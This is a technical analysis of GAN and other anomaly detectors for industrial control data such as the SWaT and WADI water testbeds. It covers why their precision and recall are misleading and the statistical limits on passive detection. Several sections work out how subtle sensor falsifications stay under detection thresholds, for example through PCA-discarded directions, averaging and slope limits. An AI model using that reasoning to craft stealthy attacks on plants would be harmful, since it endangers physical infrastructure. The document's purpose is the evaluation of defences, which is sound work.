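With $s = 0.8$, the discriminator rates an outlier at 4 as more normal than a reading at the centre. The generator almost never produces a reading of 4, while the nominal data contain a few, so $D^*$ there is 0.986. The anomaly score $1 - D^*$ is therefore 0.014 at the outlier, compared with 0.556 at the centre, and any threshold low enough to flag the outlier would also flag ordinary readings.

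Mode collapse is a more severe version of the same fault. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) describes it as large regions where the data density is high and the generator's density is close to zero. As an invented example, suppose a flow sensor reads around 0 half the time, when a pump is off, and around 10 when it is on, with a standard deviation of 1 in both states. The collapsed generator reproduces the pump-off state perfectly but never the pump-on state. The optimal discriminator's score, $D^*$, is then about 0.33 throughout the pump-off state, including for an outlier at 4. Around the pump-on state it is close to 1, and a reading of 6, four standard deviations below normal for a running pump, gets 0.9999. The score therefore distinguishes the two pump states but does not separate normal from abnormal readings within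 either one.

Haloui and colleagues worry about the opposite error, false alarms. If the generator can't produce a mode, it reconstructs normal windows from that mode badly, and the detector flags them. Both errors can occur in one detector, because the missing mode raises the residual and lowers $1 - D$. Raising the threshold to reduce the false alarms then lowers recall everywhere. *adVAE* (2019) gives mode collapse as the reason that GANs usually fail to learn the boundary of normal data well.

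GAN generators collapse easily. Haloui and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN on points from seven clusters arranged in a circle, and within eight passes through the data it was producing only one of the clusters. A Wasserstein GAN covered all seven but also placed some points between them. For plant data, Li and colleagues tracked the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two sets of samples, which settled at a small value after 30 to 50 passes. This suggests that MAD-GAN's generator had not collapsed badly. But the measure doesn't show whether the generator's spread was slightly too large or slightly too small, which determines whether an outlier looks fake or real in the table above. Comparing the spread of generated and nominal readings for each sensor would be an easy first check.

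Training several generators together should widen the range of synthetic samples. Han and colleagues randomly paired three generators with three discriminators during training and averaged the resulting anomaly scores. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this raised one detector's average AUC from 0.80 to 0.86. On KDD99, a collection of network connections, precision rose from 0.92 to 0.97 for one detector and from 0.94 to 0.97 for another, while recall, already above 0.95 for both, rose by less than half a percentage point. Wider coverage helped, but the synthetic samples still fell wherever the generators failed to reproduce the nominal data, and deliberately placing samples just outside that data requires a separate method.

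### When real and generated windows do not overlap

The solution in which the discriminator returns one half everywhere assumes that the generator can match the data. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that when the real and generated distributions never overlap, there is an optimal discriminator $D$ that returns exactly 1 on all real data and 0 on all generated data, and is flat around both. In their construction, $\delta$ is the smallest distance between the real and generated data, and $D$ equals 1 at every point within $\delta/3$ of the real data. If $\delta$ were 0.6, a manipulation could move a real window by up to 0.2 in any direction without changing its score.

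They also tested how well discriminators can separate real images from generated ones. They trained an image GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator each time and trained a discriminator from scratch. Its error dropped rapidly towards zero, and its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 training steps. This happened even with the 25-pass generator, whose images looked very good. A discriminator that can separate real from generated samples this easily doesn't have to learn the real data in detail.

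The theorem shows that a flat discriminator is one of several optimal ones. Training does not constrain the discriminator's output in the empty space between the two sets, so another optimal discriminator's output could start to fall right at the edge of the real data. Which one training produces depends on the network's architecture and on chance.

Arjovsky and Bottou explain why real and generated data fail to overlap by showing that if a generator has fewer input numbers than output numbers, its outputs lie on surfaces that have no volume in the output space, and two such surfaces almost never coincide. This explanation does not fully apply to MAD-GAN, whose generator takes 450 random numbers and produces a SWaT window of 150 values (30 time steps of five components). Its windows may still fail to overlap with real ones because of imperfect training, but the dimensions alone do not make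 this inevitable.

A discriminator trained as usual, in alternation with its generator, probably ends up between the two extremes. At both extremes, a small deviation gets the same score as a normal window, either 0.5 or 1.

### How far a Wasserstein critic's score can move

A Wasserstein GAN avoids these flat regions. Han and colleagues assumed a slope of at most 1 and worked out the form of the best critic, as its discriminator is usually called, on windows the generator can produce:

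$$D^*(x) = \max_i \big[\,D^*(x_i) - \lVert x - x_i \rVert\,\big]$$

where the $x_i$ are the training windows. If these all have similar scores, the critic's value at $x$ drops by one unit for each unit of distance from the nearest training window. That is much closer to what a detector needs than a ratio of densities. Outside the range of the generator, however, the formula does not apply, and as with an ordinary GAN the critic's value there has no effect on the objective.

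The slope limit also puts a floor under the size of manipulation that can raise an alarm. Let the anomaly score $A(x)$ be a constant minus the critic's value, so that higher means less normal. If the slope never exceeds $K$, a change to the window can't lift its score to the threshold $\tau$ unless the size of the change is at least

$$\frac{\tau - A(x)}{K}$$

If a window scores 0.2, the threshold is 0.5 and $K$ is 1, no change smaller than 0.3 can raise an alarm. A larger change might not raise one either.

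The distance covers the whole window. Suppose a critic scores 30 readings per sensor, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and a tank's level has a maximum of 1,000 millimetres. A distance of 0.3 then equals an error of 150 millimetres in one reading, or a constant offset of 27 millimetres in all 30. If ten sensors are off for the whole window, the error in each is less than 1% of its maximum. Smaller changes cannot trigger an alarm on a window that scored 0.2 before the change.

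The limit also applies to ordinary sensor noise, so it doesn't make a detector insensitive by itself. If noise moves normal scores only between 0.18 and 0.22, the engineer can set the threshold at 0.23, which leaves almost no margin. The margin is wide when normal scores vary a lot, for example because the plant has several operating states and the critic scores some as less typical than others. The engineer then has to set the threshold above the scores of the least typical normal state, which leaves room for manipulation in every other state.

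The direction of the change also matters. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) shows that the best critic has a slope of 1 along straight lines joining real samples to the generated samples matched with them. A small change at right angles to such a line hardly affects the score, even though the critic is as steep as the limit allows. The generator's errors therefore determine which manipulations the critic responds to, much as in an ordinary GAN.

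A trained critic satisfies the limit only approximately. The first Wasserstein GANs enforced it by clipping every network parameter to a fixed range. Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipping pushed critics towards overly simple functions, and replaced it with a penalty that discourages slopes other than 1 but does not rule them out. Badakhshan and Zhang use this penalty in their energy-system detector. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that increasing the penalty's weight enforces the limit more strongly but makes the critic less flexible.

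Wei, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, point out that the penalty leaves much of the space unchecked, especially near the real data, where the slope can exceed 1. Subtly manipulated windows fall in this region. In experiments by Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties*, standard methods failed to enforce the limit. If the true slope near a nominal window were 3, the floor in the example would be 0.1 instead of 0.3. Calculating the slope of a finished critic at a sample of nominal windows is more informative than assuming it is 1.

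Wei and colleagues' remedy would probably make a detector worse. They add a term that compares the critic's outputs for two slightly disturbed versions of each real sample and, in the setting they used, penalises any difference. This improved image generation and reduced overfitting, but it also flattens the critic around nominal data, so small deviations change the score even less.

### Anomalies that the generator can reproduce

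The residual is meant to catch anomalies that the discriminator misses. This works only if a generator trained on normal data alone reconstructs anomalous data poorly. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection*, a survey of recent methods. It is plausible for large deviations, but a subtle manipulation stays close to the original window, which the generator can nearly reproduce.

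When a detector searches for the generated window that best matches its input, a manipulation can raise the residual by at most the size of the change it makes. Suppose the best match for an untouched window leaves a residual of 0.03, and a manipulation changes the window's values by 0.05 in total. The old match would now leave a residual of at most 0.08, and the best match for the altered window must be at least as good. This limit is exact for a search that minimises the residual and approximate for MAD-GAN's search, which maximises similarity. It does not apply to a detector with an encoder, whose reconstruction can change sharply when the input changes slightly.

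The residual often rises by much less than this limit allows, because the search finds a new match. MAD-GAN's search can adjust 450 numbers to fit 150 values. The generator's fixed parameters still restrict what it can produce, so a perfect fit isn't guaranteed, but the search has a lot of freedom. It may settle on an input that would almost never come up as a random draw, for which the generator had no training and might produce an abnormal window. Haloui and colleagues guard against this by adding a penalty to the search:

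$$-\lambda_z \log P(z)$$

Here $P(z)$ is the probability density of the random inputs used in training, and $\lambda_z$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is larger for unlikely inputs, so the search stays near inputs like those the generator was trained on. MAD-GAN's published search has no such term.

In Haloui and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, detection depended heavily on which digit was the anomaly. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on nine of the ten digits and treated the tenth as abnormal. When 0 was left out of training, the critic alone failed to separate the zeros from the other digits, and residuals from a search separated more than half of them. An encoder did much better, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 97% (a summary of performance over all thresholds, where 100% is perfect). The same design reached only 57% when 7 was left out and 51% when 1 was left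 out, probably because both digits consist of one or two plain strokes, which a generator trained on the other digits can nearly draw. When 4 was left out, the model redrew fours as nines, so the residual measured only the difference between a 4 and a similar 9.

A manipulated window of sensor data resembles its nearest normal window far more closely than an image of a 4 resembles an image of a 9. Digit images are still an imperfect guide to industrial plants, because tight physical relations between a plant's sensors restrict what a good generator should produce.

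### Averaging over time

Even if an attack raises the residuals of some readings, averaging can bring the score below the threshold. Suppose a detector scores each window of 30 readings by its mean residual. Normal readings have a residual of 0.03, and an attack raises it to 0.33 for five readings. The window's mean is (5 × 0.33 + 25 × 0.03)/30 = 0.08, so a threshold of 0.10 misses an attack that is obvious in the individual readings.

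MAD-GAN can also miss an attack because it averages each moment's loss over the overlapping windows that contain it, usually three. An LSTM starts each window with an empty memory, so it has no earlier readings to compare with a falsified level at the beginning. Suppose the loss for one moment is 0.10 in the window where it comes first, 0.12 in the next and 0.38 in the one with the most context. The mean is 0.20, so a threshold of 0.25 triggers no alarm, even though the loss in the third window alone would have exceeded it.

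Averaging also has a benefit, because it reduces noise. If the noise in $n$ readings is independent, their mean has a noise level $\sqrt{n}$ times lower than that of a single reading. An attack that affects $k$ of the readings shrinks to $k/n$ of its height. It therefore stands out more clearly after averaging if

$$k > \sqrt{n}$$

At one reading a second, the break-even attack length is between five and six seconds for 30 readings and about 17 seconds for 300. The attacks on SWaT lasted at least two minutes, according to Li and colleagues, so averaging probably helped to detect most of them. Li and colleagues' tests of different window lengths are consistent with this, since windows of 300 readings had above-average recall on SWaT, though with markedly lower precision. Averaging is a more serious problem for brief falsifications, which the public datasets barely test.

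### What principal components discard

Principal component analysis can remove an attack before the GAN receives the data. For example, two flow meters at opposite ends of a pipe might have a correlation of 0.95. If their readings are standardised, the first principal component lies along their sum and has a variance of 1.95, while the second lies along their difference and has a variance of 0.05. Keeping only the first component retains 97.5% of the total variance but discards the difference between the readings.

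The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a pair of readings is, counting each direction in units of its own normal variation:

$$d^2 = \frac{(x_1 + x_2)^2}{2 \times 1.95} + \frac{(x_1 - x_2)^2}{2 \times 0.05}$$

The table applies it to three deviations in which every sensor reading is within one standard deviation of its mean. The percentages are for jointly normal readings.

| Deviation | $d^2$ | Normal pairs at least as unusual | Distance from the mean on the first component |
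|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.03 | 60% | 1.01 standard deviations |
| (1, 0) | 10.3 | 0.6% | 0.51 standard deviations |
| (1, −1) | 40 | 2 in a billion | 0 |

The deviation (1, −1) is extremely abnormal because one meter reads high while the other reads low, but its first component is exactly at the centre of the nominal data. A GAN trained on that component alone would rate the reading as completely typical, and no improvement to the generator or discriminator could change this. Altering a single meter, the deviation (1, 0), also becomes harder to detect. It is among the rarest 0.6% of pairs, but on the first component it is closer to the centre than most normal readings.

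The relations that hold most tightly in normal operation have the least variance, so principal component analysis (PCA) discards them first. The five components MAD-GAN keeps for SWaT leave out less than 0.5% of the variance. If each of the 51 variables were standardised, the total variance would be 51, and the 46 discarded directions would share at most 0.255 of it. The average discarded direction would have a standard deviation of about 0.07. A change of 0.5 along that direction would be nearly seven standard deviations, but PCA would remove it before the data reached the GAN.

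Li and colleagues found no such loss when they tested MAD-GAN with different numbers of components, but their results don't settle the question. Recall was 95.3% with five components and 93.0% with all 51 variables. Precision was 27% and 14%, which implies that the detector flagged about 36% of normal readings with five components and nearly 80% with all the variables. A detector that raises so many alarms catches most attacks regardless of its input. Recall also fell to 81.3% with six components and recovered to 91.9% with seven, so differences between training runs may explain more than the number of components does. In addition, most of the SWaT attacks produced large physical effects, which the leading components capture well.

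A detector can keep the speed of a reduced input without losing this information. It can subtract the part of each reading that the kept components explain and monitor the size of the remainder. For the deviation (1, −1), the remainder has a length of 1.41, more than six times its normal standard deviation of 0.22.

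## Why precision comes out high and recall low

Precision and recall are averages over whatever attacks a recording contains. If half of the attacks are gross deviations and a detector catches only those, nearly all of its alarms can be correct while it misses every subtle manipulation. MAD-GAN's main result on SWaT also combines high precision with low recall, but the way its developers selected their results makes the cause hard to determine.

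### MAD-GAN's selected results

Li and colleagues trained MAD-GAN for 100 passes at each of ten window lengths. Their results table has three rows per dataset, one each for the best precision, F1 and recall. The last column below is calculated from the precision, the recall and the share of attacked readings, which is 12% in SWaT and 6% in WADI.

| Dataset | Chosen for | Precision | Recall | F1 | Normal readings flagged |
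|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Best precision | 99.99% | 54.80% | 0.70 | about 0.001% |
| SWaT | Best F1 | 98.97% | 63.74% | 0.77 | 0.09% |
| SWaT | Best recall | 12.20% | 99.98% | 0.22 | 98% |
| WADI | Best precision | 46.98% | 24.58% | 0.32 | 1.8% |
| WADI | Best F1 | 41.44% | 33.92% | 0.37 | 3.1% |
| WADI | Best recall | 6.46% | 99.99% | 0.12 | 92% |

At its most precise on SWaT, MAD-GAN raised only a handful of false alarms on 396,000 normal readings, but it missed 45% of the attacked ones. Li and colleagues write that it achieved "nearly 100% precision and recall" on SWaT, but no row of their table shows both near 100%.

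In the best-recall rows, the detector is almost always in alarm. Its precision on SWaT is 12.20%, barely better than flagging every reading would achieve. On WADI it flags 92% of normal operation, so an alarm gives the operator almost no information, though Li and colleagues call the low precision there acceptable.

Abshari and Sridhar say that a very conservative threshold, which flags only the most obvious anomalies, produces the best-precision row, and that an aggressive threshold produces the best-recall row. Recall rises as precision falls on both datasets, which fits this explanation but does not establish it. Li and colleagues picked each row from among several settings by its score on the test data, and the table does not give the window length or training pass behind each one. The three rows may therefore come from three different networks, and if so, no single detector offers all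 three trade-offs. Picking by test score also means that every row overstates the performance a plant without labelled attacks could expect, because the plant could not choose its settings this way.

MAD-GAN does worse on WADI than on SWaT, which Li and colleagues attribute to WADI's rarer attacks and larger number of variables. The rarer attacks explain very little of the drop in precision. If MAD-GAN had kept its best-F1 recall and false-positive rate from SWaT, halving the share of attacks would have lowered its precision from 99.0% to 97.8%. Its actual precision on WADI was 41.4%, so the scores of normal and attacked readings must overlap far more there.

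The share of attacks matters much more in KDD99, the third dataset used to test MAD-GAN, which consists of network connections. The MAD-GAN paper reports that 80% of the test records are attacks, so flagging every record would give a precision of 80% and an F1 of 0.89. MAD-GAN's best F1 on this dataset was 0.90.

### A mixture of easy and hard attacks

A detector can reach results like those on SWaT while missing nearly every subtle attack. Suppose a test recording has 100,000 windows, 7,000 with gross attacks and 5,000 with subtle ones. The detector catches 99% of the gross attacks and 2% of the subtle ones, and flags 0.05% of the 88,000 normal windows.

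The detector therefore raises 6,930 + 100 = 7,030 correct alarms and 44 false ones. Precision is 7,030/7,074, or 99.4%, and recall is 7,030/12,000, or 58.6%. Both figures are close to MAD-GAN's on SWaT. The subtle attacks barely affect precision, which would still be 99.4% if the detector missed all of them.

Recall follows directly from the mix. If $g$ is the share of attacks that are gross, then

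$$R = g\,R_{\text{gross}} + (1-g)\,R_{\text{subtle}}$$

Precision $P$ also depends on the false-positive rate $F$ and on the share $\pi$ of windows that are attacked:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R}{F}$$

The left side is the number of correct alarms per false alarm, which in the example is (12/88) × (0.586/0.0005), or about 160. A tiny $F$ keeps this ratio high even if $R$ is low.

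If all 12,000 attacks are subtle, the detector catches 240 of them and still raises 44 false alarms, so precision is 84.5% and recall is 2%. An engineer who looked only at precision might think the detector had become slightly worse.

Rarer attacks have the opposite effect. If only 100 of the 100,000 windows contain attacks, with the original mix of attacks, the detector catches about 59 and raises 50 false alarms. Recall stays at 58.6%, but precision drops to about 54%, even though the detector hasn't changed. Precision measured on a recording that is 12% attacks is therefore a poor predictor of precision at a plant that may go years without an attack.

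Lowering the threshold would catch more of the subtle attacks but also raise more false alarms. If the scores of normal, subtle and gross windows each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the example's figures imply that the average subtle attack scores 1.24 standard deviations above the average normal window, and the average gross attack 5.62 above it.

| False-positive rate | Subtle attacks caught | Overall recall | Precision, 12% attacked | F1, 12% attacked | Precision, 0.1% attacked |
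|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2% | 59% | 99% | 0.74 | 54% |
| 0.5% | 9% | 62% | 94% | 0.75 | 11% |
| 1% | 14% | 64% | 90% | 0.75 | 6% |
| 5% | 34% | 73% | 66% | 0.69 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 89% | 96% | 21% | 0.34 | 0.2% |

F1 peaks at a false-positive rate between 0.5% and 1%, where the detector still misses about nine in ten subtle attacks. Tuning this detector for F1 therefore gives high precision and low recall. An operator who wants few false alarms will choose a similar threshold. If a detector scores a new window every 10 seconds, as MAD-GAN does, a false-positive rate of 0.05% produces about four false alarms a day, and 5% produces more than 400.

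The bottom row resembles MAD-GAN's results on SWaT with different numbers of principal components, which had high recall and low precision. The same design can therefore produce either this pattern or the reverse.

### Detectors with and without a GAN

High precision with lower recall does not require a GAN, since autoencoders trained without an adversary show the same pattern. Ogunsusi (2023), in *From Patterns to Threats*, trained one on normal network traffic from a testbed of sensors and industrial devices, and chose the threshold with the best F1 on labelled validation data. Over five training runs, precision averaged 96.0%, recall 73.5% and the false-positive rate 1.1%. A simpler autoencoder with one hidden layer had a precision of 93% and a recall of 60%. Attacks made up 27% of the records, more than twice the share in SWaT. Network traffic also differs from sensor readings, so the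 absolute figures don't carry over to a water plant.

Results on the water datasets support this. In Abshari and Sridhar's comparison, GDN, which predicts each sensor's readings from a learned graph of related sensors, has a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 68.1% on SWaT. On WADI, its precision is 97.5% and its recall is 40.2%. A support vector machine, a much older type of model, has a precision of 92.5% and a recall of 69.9% on SWaT. ADT is the only detector in the comparison that exceeds 99% on both measures. Abshari and Sridhar credit its architecture, but they collected the figures from the original papers, and differences in how those papers counted a detection could also explain the gap between ADT and the other detectors.

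A GAN-based detector can also have low precision. EGAN, an earlier GAN detector that Li and colleagues tested for comparison, had a precision of 41% and a recall of 68% on SWaT.

The reverse pattern is clearer still in a detector for cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Li, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting stealthy cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles*, simulated 20 vehicles on a ring road and trained a GAN on the speed, spacing and acceleration of normal traffic. They set the threshold on separate normal data. Recall was 1.00 for all three attack types and all six window lengths, and precision was between 0.75 and 0.85.

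With two-second windows, precision was 0.78 and accuracy 86%. Those figures imply that about half of the test data came from attacks and that the detector flagged about 28% of normal windows. A car driving normally would set off a false alarm every seven seconds on average. If attacks made up 12% of the data, as in SWaT, precision would be about 33%.

Perfect recall is much less impressive with a threshold that low. Some of the attacks were also far from subtle. One type disturbed the vehicle's acceleration with random noise, typically several times larger than 0.6 metres per second squared, the maximum acceleration the simulation allows a cruise-control car. Another type delayed the sensor data by one second and left speeds close to normal, yet recall was again 1.00, so the low threshold probably contributed as much as the size of the disturbances. For two-second windows, precision and accuracy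 were the same across all three attack types, as expected when recall is 100%, because false alarms on the normal data are then the only errors.

### Thresholds that an operator could not have chosen

Choosing a threshold on labelled test data also hides the problem that normal operation changes over time. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used a measure based on the squared Mahalanobis distance to score the saved residuals of five published detectors, none of them a GAN. They set each threshold so that 1% of the normal training readings exceeded it.

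On SWaT's test recording, four of the five detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of normal readings at their thresholds. Their recall was 93% or more only because they were nearly always in alarm. The fifth, GeCo, which builds explicit models of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3% of normal readings and caught 69% of attacked ones. The recording's shift therefore affects some ways of modelling the plant far more than others.

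A threshold chosen with the test labels would be above the shifted scores and remove most of these false alarms. The published precision would then look excellent, but an engineer who had only the training recording to set the threshold would have installed a detector that raised an alarm four-fifths of the time. The same shift may explain part of MAD-GAN's low precision in the tests with different numbers of components, though Li and colleagues' figures are not enough to confirm it.

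A threshold that moves with the data reduces false positives but lowers recall. Shi and colleagues also set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores from a 12-hour window that ended one hour earlier. For the four affected detectors, the false-positive rate fell to between 2% and 10%, and recall fell to between 1% and 71%. One attack on SWaT lasts about ten hours. As it fills the window, its high scores raise the threshold, which makes the rest of the attack harder to detect.

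Even a modest shift can change which detector looks better. On HAI, a dataset from another industrial testbed, Shi and colleagues compared two ways of scoring GDN's residuals, with thresholds meant to flag 0.5% of normal readings. GDN's usual kind of score flagged 0.51% of normal readings and caught 38% of attacked ones. The Mahalanobis score flagged 2.19% of normal readings and caught 72% of attacked ones. Attacks make up about 2% of HAI, so the usual score has the higher precision, about 64% compared with 44%, even though it missed most of the attacked readings.

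### What the recorded attacks look like

Many attacks in the public datasets change sensor readings by large amounts. In Li and colleagues' SWaT example, the attacker makes a level sensor report 200 millimetres when the tank's actual level is 800. In their WADI example, a tank's reported level drops from 76% of capacity to 10%. A detector can notice either change without knowing how the sensors relate to each other.

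Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026), in *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*, checked how common such changes are. For each labelled attack, they calculated every sensor's mean and standard deviation over the preceding 300 normal readings, then looked for sensors that moved more than three standard deviations from that mean during the attack. All 35 attack segments in SWaT and all 14 in WADI contained at least one such sensor. In the median SWaT attack, at least one sensor was more than ten standard deviations from its mean 87% of the time. In the median WADI attack, the figure was 95%.

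The attacks are harder to detect than these figures suggest. Three hundred readings cover only five minutes, and a tank that fills normally for the next half hour will also move many standard deviations from its earlier level. Pinet and colleagues applied the test only to labelled attacks, so their results don't show how often normal operation would fail it. A large deviation may also be in a sensor other than the falsified one, because a real disturbance spreads through the plant.

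In one study, researchers took a recent detector that treats each sensor separately and built a second version that models all sensors together. The joint version did no better on any of seven datasets, including SWaT. The researchers also used synthetic data in which every sensor kept its usual distribution and only the relations between sensors changed. On this data, detectors that treated sensors separately did little better than chance, while a simple linear autoencoder across all sensors reached an average AUC of 0.97 on one kind of change and 0.84 on another. Joint modelling therefore matters for detecting manipulations that keep each sensor within its normal range, but the benchmarks contain too few of these attacks for it to improve the scores.

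A high average can also hide a single attack that the detector misses completely. Shi and colleagues split the HAI attacks into 50 intervals and calculated GDN's AUC for each. The overall AUC was 0.89 and the median across intervals was 0.95, but the lowest was 0.25. GDN rated the readings in that interval as less anomalous than most normal readings.

A single long attack distorts SWaT's averages even more. It lasted ten hours, which at one reading a second is about 36,000 readings, roughly two-thirds of the 54,621 labelled as attacks. Li and colleagues' table gives 25 minutes as the longest attack, so they may not have known how much weight this one has. A detector that caught all of it and missed every other attack would have a recall of about 66%. Many published recalls on SWaT are close to this, including MAD-GAN's 64% and GDN's 68%. That could be a coincidence, and measuring recall for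 each attack separately would settle the question. When Shi and colleagues excluded the long attack from scoring, the AUC of one detector, TranAD, rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

Concern about easy benchmarks predates most GAN detectors for plants. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) showed that a single line of basic code, with settings chosen separately for each series by brute-force search, could find the anomalies in 316 (86%) of the 367 time series in a popular Yahoo collection. This shows that the anomalies are simple, not that the line would make a useful detector. They also found wrong labels, and test series in which more than half of the readings were anomalous, a proportion that inflates precision as it does in KDD99. Their examples came from web services, servers and spacecraft, and they did not examine SWaT or WADI. Pinet and colleagues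 cite a later audit that did, and that judged both unsuitable for comparing detectors, partly because the data shift between recordings.

One remedy is to score the hard anomalies separately. Apartsin and Aperstein run a trivial detector, set aside the anomalies it finds, and report results on the rest. They argue that the easy anomalies, which are the majority, otherwise determine the overall scores. For a plant, this would give a direct estimate of $R_{\text{subtle}}$, provided the recording contains enough subtle attacks.

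### Full credit for a single alarm

Point adjustment hides missed readings because it counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), a detector has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.32. With the same alarms, adjustment raises these scores to 0.92, 0.79 and 0.85. Precision rises along with recall because adjustment adds correct detections without adding false alarms.

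The idea behind it is reasonable. An operator may need only one alarm to start investigating, so a detector should not lose credit for going quiet halfway through an attack. The trouble is that long attacks are easy to hit by accident. If a program flags each reading at random with probability $q$, it catches at least one reading of an attack of length $L$ with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^L$$

With $q$ = 1%, the random program has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of the 300 readings in a five-minute attack. If such attacks make up 12% of a recording, the program has a recall of 1%, a precision of 12% and an F1 of 0.02 without adjustment. With adjustment, recall is 95%, precision is 93% and F1 is 0.94. MAD-GAN's best F1 on SWaT, without adjustment, was 0.77.

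The same happens on real data. Apartsin and Aperstein, citing Kim and colleagues (2022), report that random scores beat every leading model under this rule on both SWaT and WADI. A subtle attack that the detector can't distinguish from normal operation therefore has a good chance of counting as fully detected if it lasts long enough for one false alarm to fall inside it.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes stricter versions. One requires the detector to flag a set percentage of an attack before the evaluator adjusts the rest. At 20%, the random program would need 60 alarms during a five-minute attack, but it would raise three on average. Another version accepts only alarms in the first few readings of an attack, so it also rewards early detection. Where one warning per attack is enough, the paper recommends the composite F-score, which combines the share of attacks detected with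 the precision of the unadjusted alarms. The random program would score about 0.21.

Researchers have been slow to stop using point adjustment. *DARTs* (2025), a detector tested on SWaT and WADI, still uses it for all reported results. *PaAno* (2026) drops it and adds measures that do not depend on a threshold.

Random detectors can score well on some of the replacement measures when researchers report the best of several runs, as Li and colleagues did. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) ran random detectors on six collections of time series, though not on SWaT or WADI, and counted how often they scored at least 90% as high as the best real detector. In the largest collection, a single random run did so on at most 11% of the series under any of the newer measures. The best of three runs did so on a quarter of the series under affiliation-F1, which gives credit for alarms close in time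 to an anomaly. Under measures based on the ROC curve, the share reached a quarter after nine to 11 runs. Under measures based on precision and recall over all thresholds, it barely rose however many runs Lyu allowed, except on one collection.

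## The statistical limit on any detector that only watches

A passive detector observes readings without acting on the process. Every detector described so far is passive, and the same inequality limits their recall, whether or not they use a GAN. The limit depends only on how much the manipulated data differ from nominal data, so it can separate misses caused by a poor model from misses that no model could avoid.

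### A ceiling on recall

Let $P$ be the distribution of nominal windows and $Q$ the distribution of manipulated ones. A detector raises an alarm for some set $A$ of windows. Its false-positive rate $F$ is the probability that a nominal window falls in $A$, and its recall $R$ is the probability that a manipulated window does. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of windows:

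$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \max_B |Q(B) - P(B)| = \frac{1}{2}\int |q(x) - p(x)|\,dx$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The alarm set $A$ is one of the sets $B$, so

$$R - F = Q(A) - P(A) \le \text{TV}(P,Q), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad R \le F + \text{TV}(P,Q).$$

If the distance is 0.2, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can't have a recall above 21%, however well it models the plant.

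The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is often easier to calculate:

$$D(Q\|P) = \int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx$$

It is the average evidence, on a log scale, that a manipulated window provides against being nominal. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, it has no upper limit, and it adds up over independent readings. Pinsker's inequality connects it to the total variation distance:

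$$\text{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\|P)}$$

*Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses this inequality to justify the divergence as a measure of how hard an attack is to detect. Pinsker's bound stops being useful once $D$ reaches 2, because it then allows a recall of 100%. The paper also gives a second bound, that the false-positive rate plus the miss rate is at least $\frac{1}{2}e^{-D}$, which is above zero for any finite divergence.

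### A shift of half a standard deviation

Suppose a sensor's standardised readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a manipulation raises the mean to 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is $0.5^2/2 = 0.125$, so Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to at most 0.25. The exact distance is 0.197. Recall can exceed the false-positive rate by at most this distance, so at a false-positive rate of 1%, recall can't exceed 20.7%.

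The best achievable recall is far lower. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test at a given false-positive rate raises an alarm when the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ exceeds some threshold. Here the ratio increases with $x$, so the test flags high readings. One per cent of normal readings lie above 2.33, and the recall is

$$1 - \Phi(2.33 - 0.5) = 3.4\%$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The detector would reach the full gap of 0.197 only with a threshold of 0.25, where it catches 60% of manipulated readings and flags 40% of normal ones.

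The 3.4% also applies only when the direction of the shift is known. A test for shifts in either direction catches 2.0%.

Averaging makes the shift much easier to detect. The mean of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the shift of 0.5 is five standard deviations of the mean. Recall at the same false-positive rate is then $\Phi(5 - 2.33) = 99.6\%$.

| Independent readings | KL divergence | Total variation distance | Pinsker's bound on it | Best recall at 1% false positives |
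|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.197 | 0.25 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 23% |
| 30 | 3.75 | 0.83 | no limit | 66% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 0.99 | no limit | 99.6% |

For long records, the miss rate in this example falls roughly as $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the divergence of the whole record. That approximation is poor at 100 readings. It predicts about four misses in a million, while the best test misses about four in a thousand. Patil and colleagues warn that the divergence may not be an appropriate measure of stealth over short records, and this thousandfold error seems to support their warning.

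### Tests that accumulate evidence

A fixed average of 100 readings has to fill up with manipulated data before it works at full strength. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test has no fixed window. It keeps a running total,

$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$, after which it restarts from zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a guide to industrial quality control, recommends setting the allowance $k$ to half the shift that the engineer wants to catch quickly. For a shift of 0.5, $k$ is 0.25. In normal operation each step then subtracts 0.25 on average and the total stays near zero. Under the manipulation, each step adds 0.25 on average.

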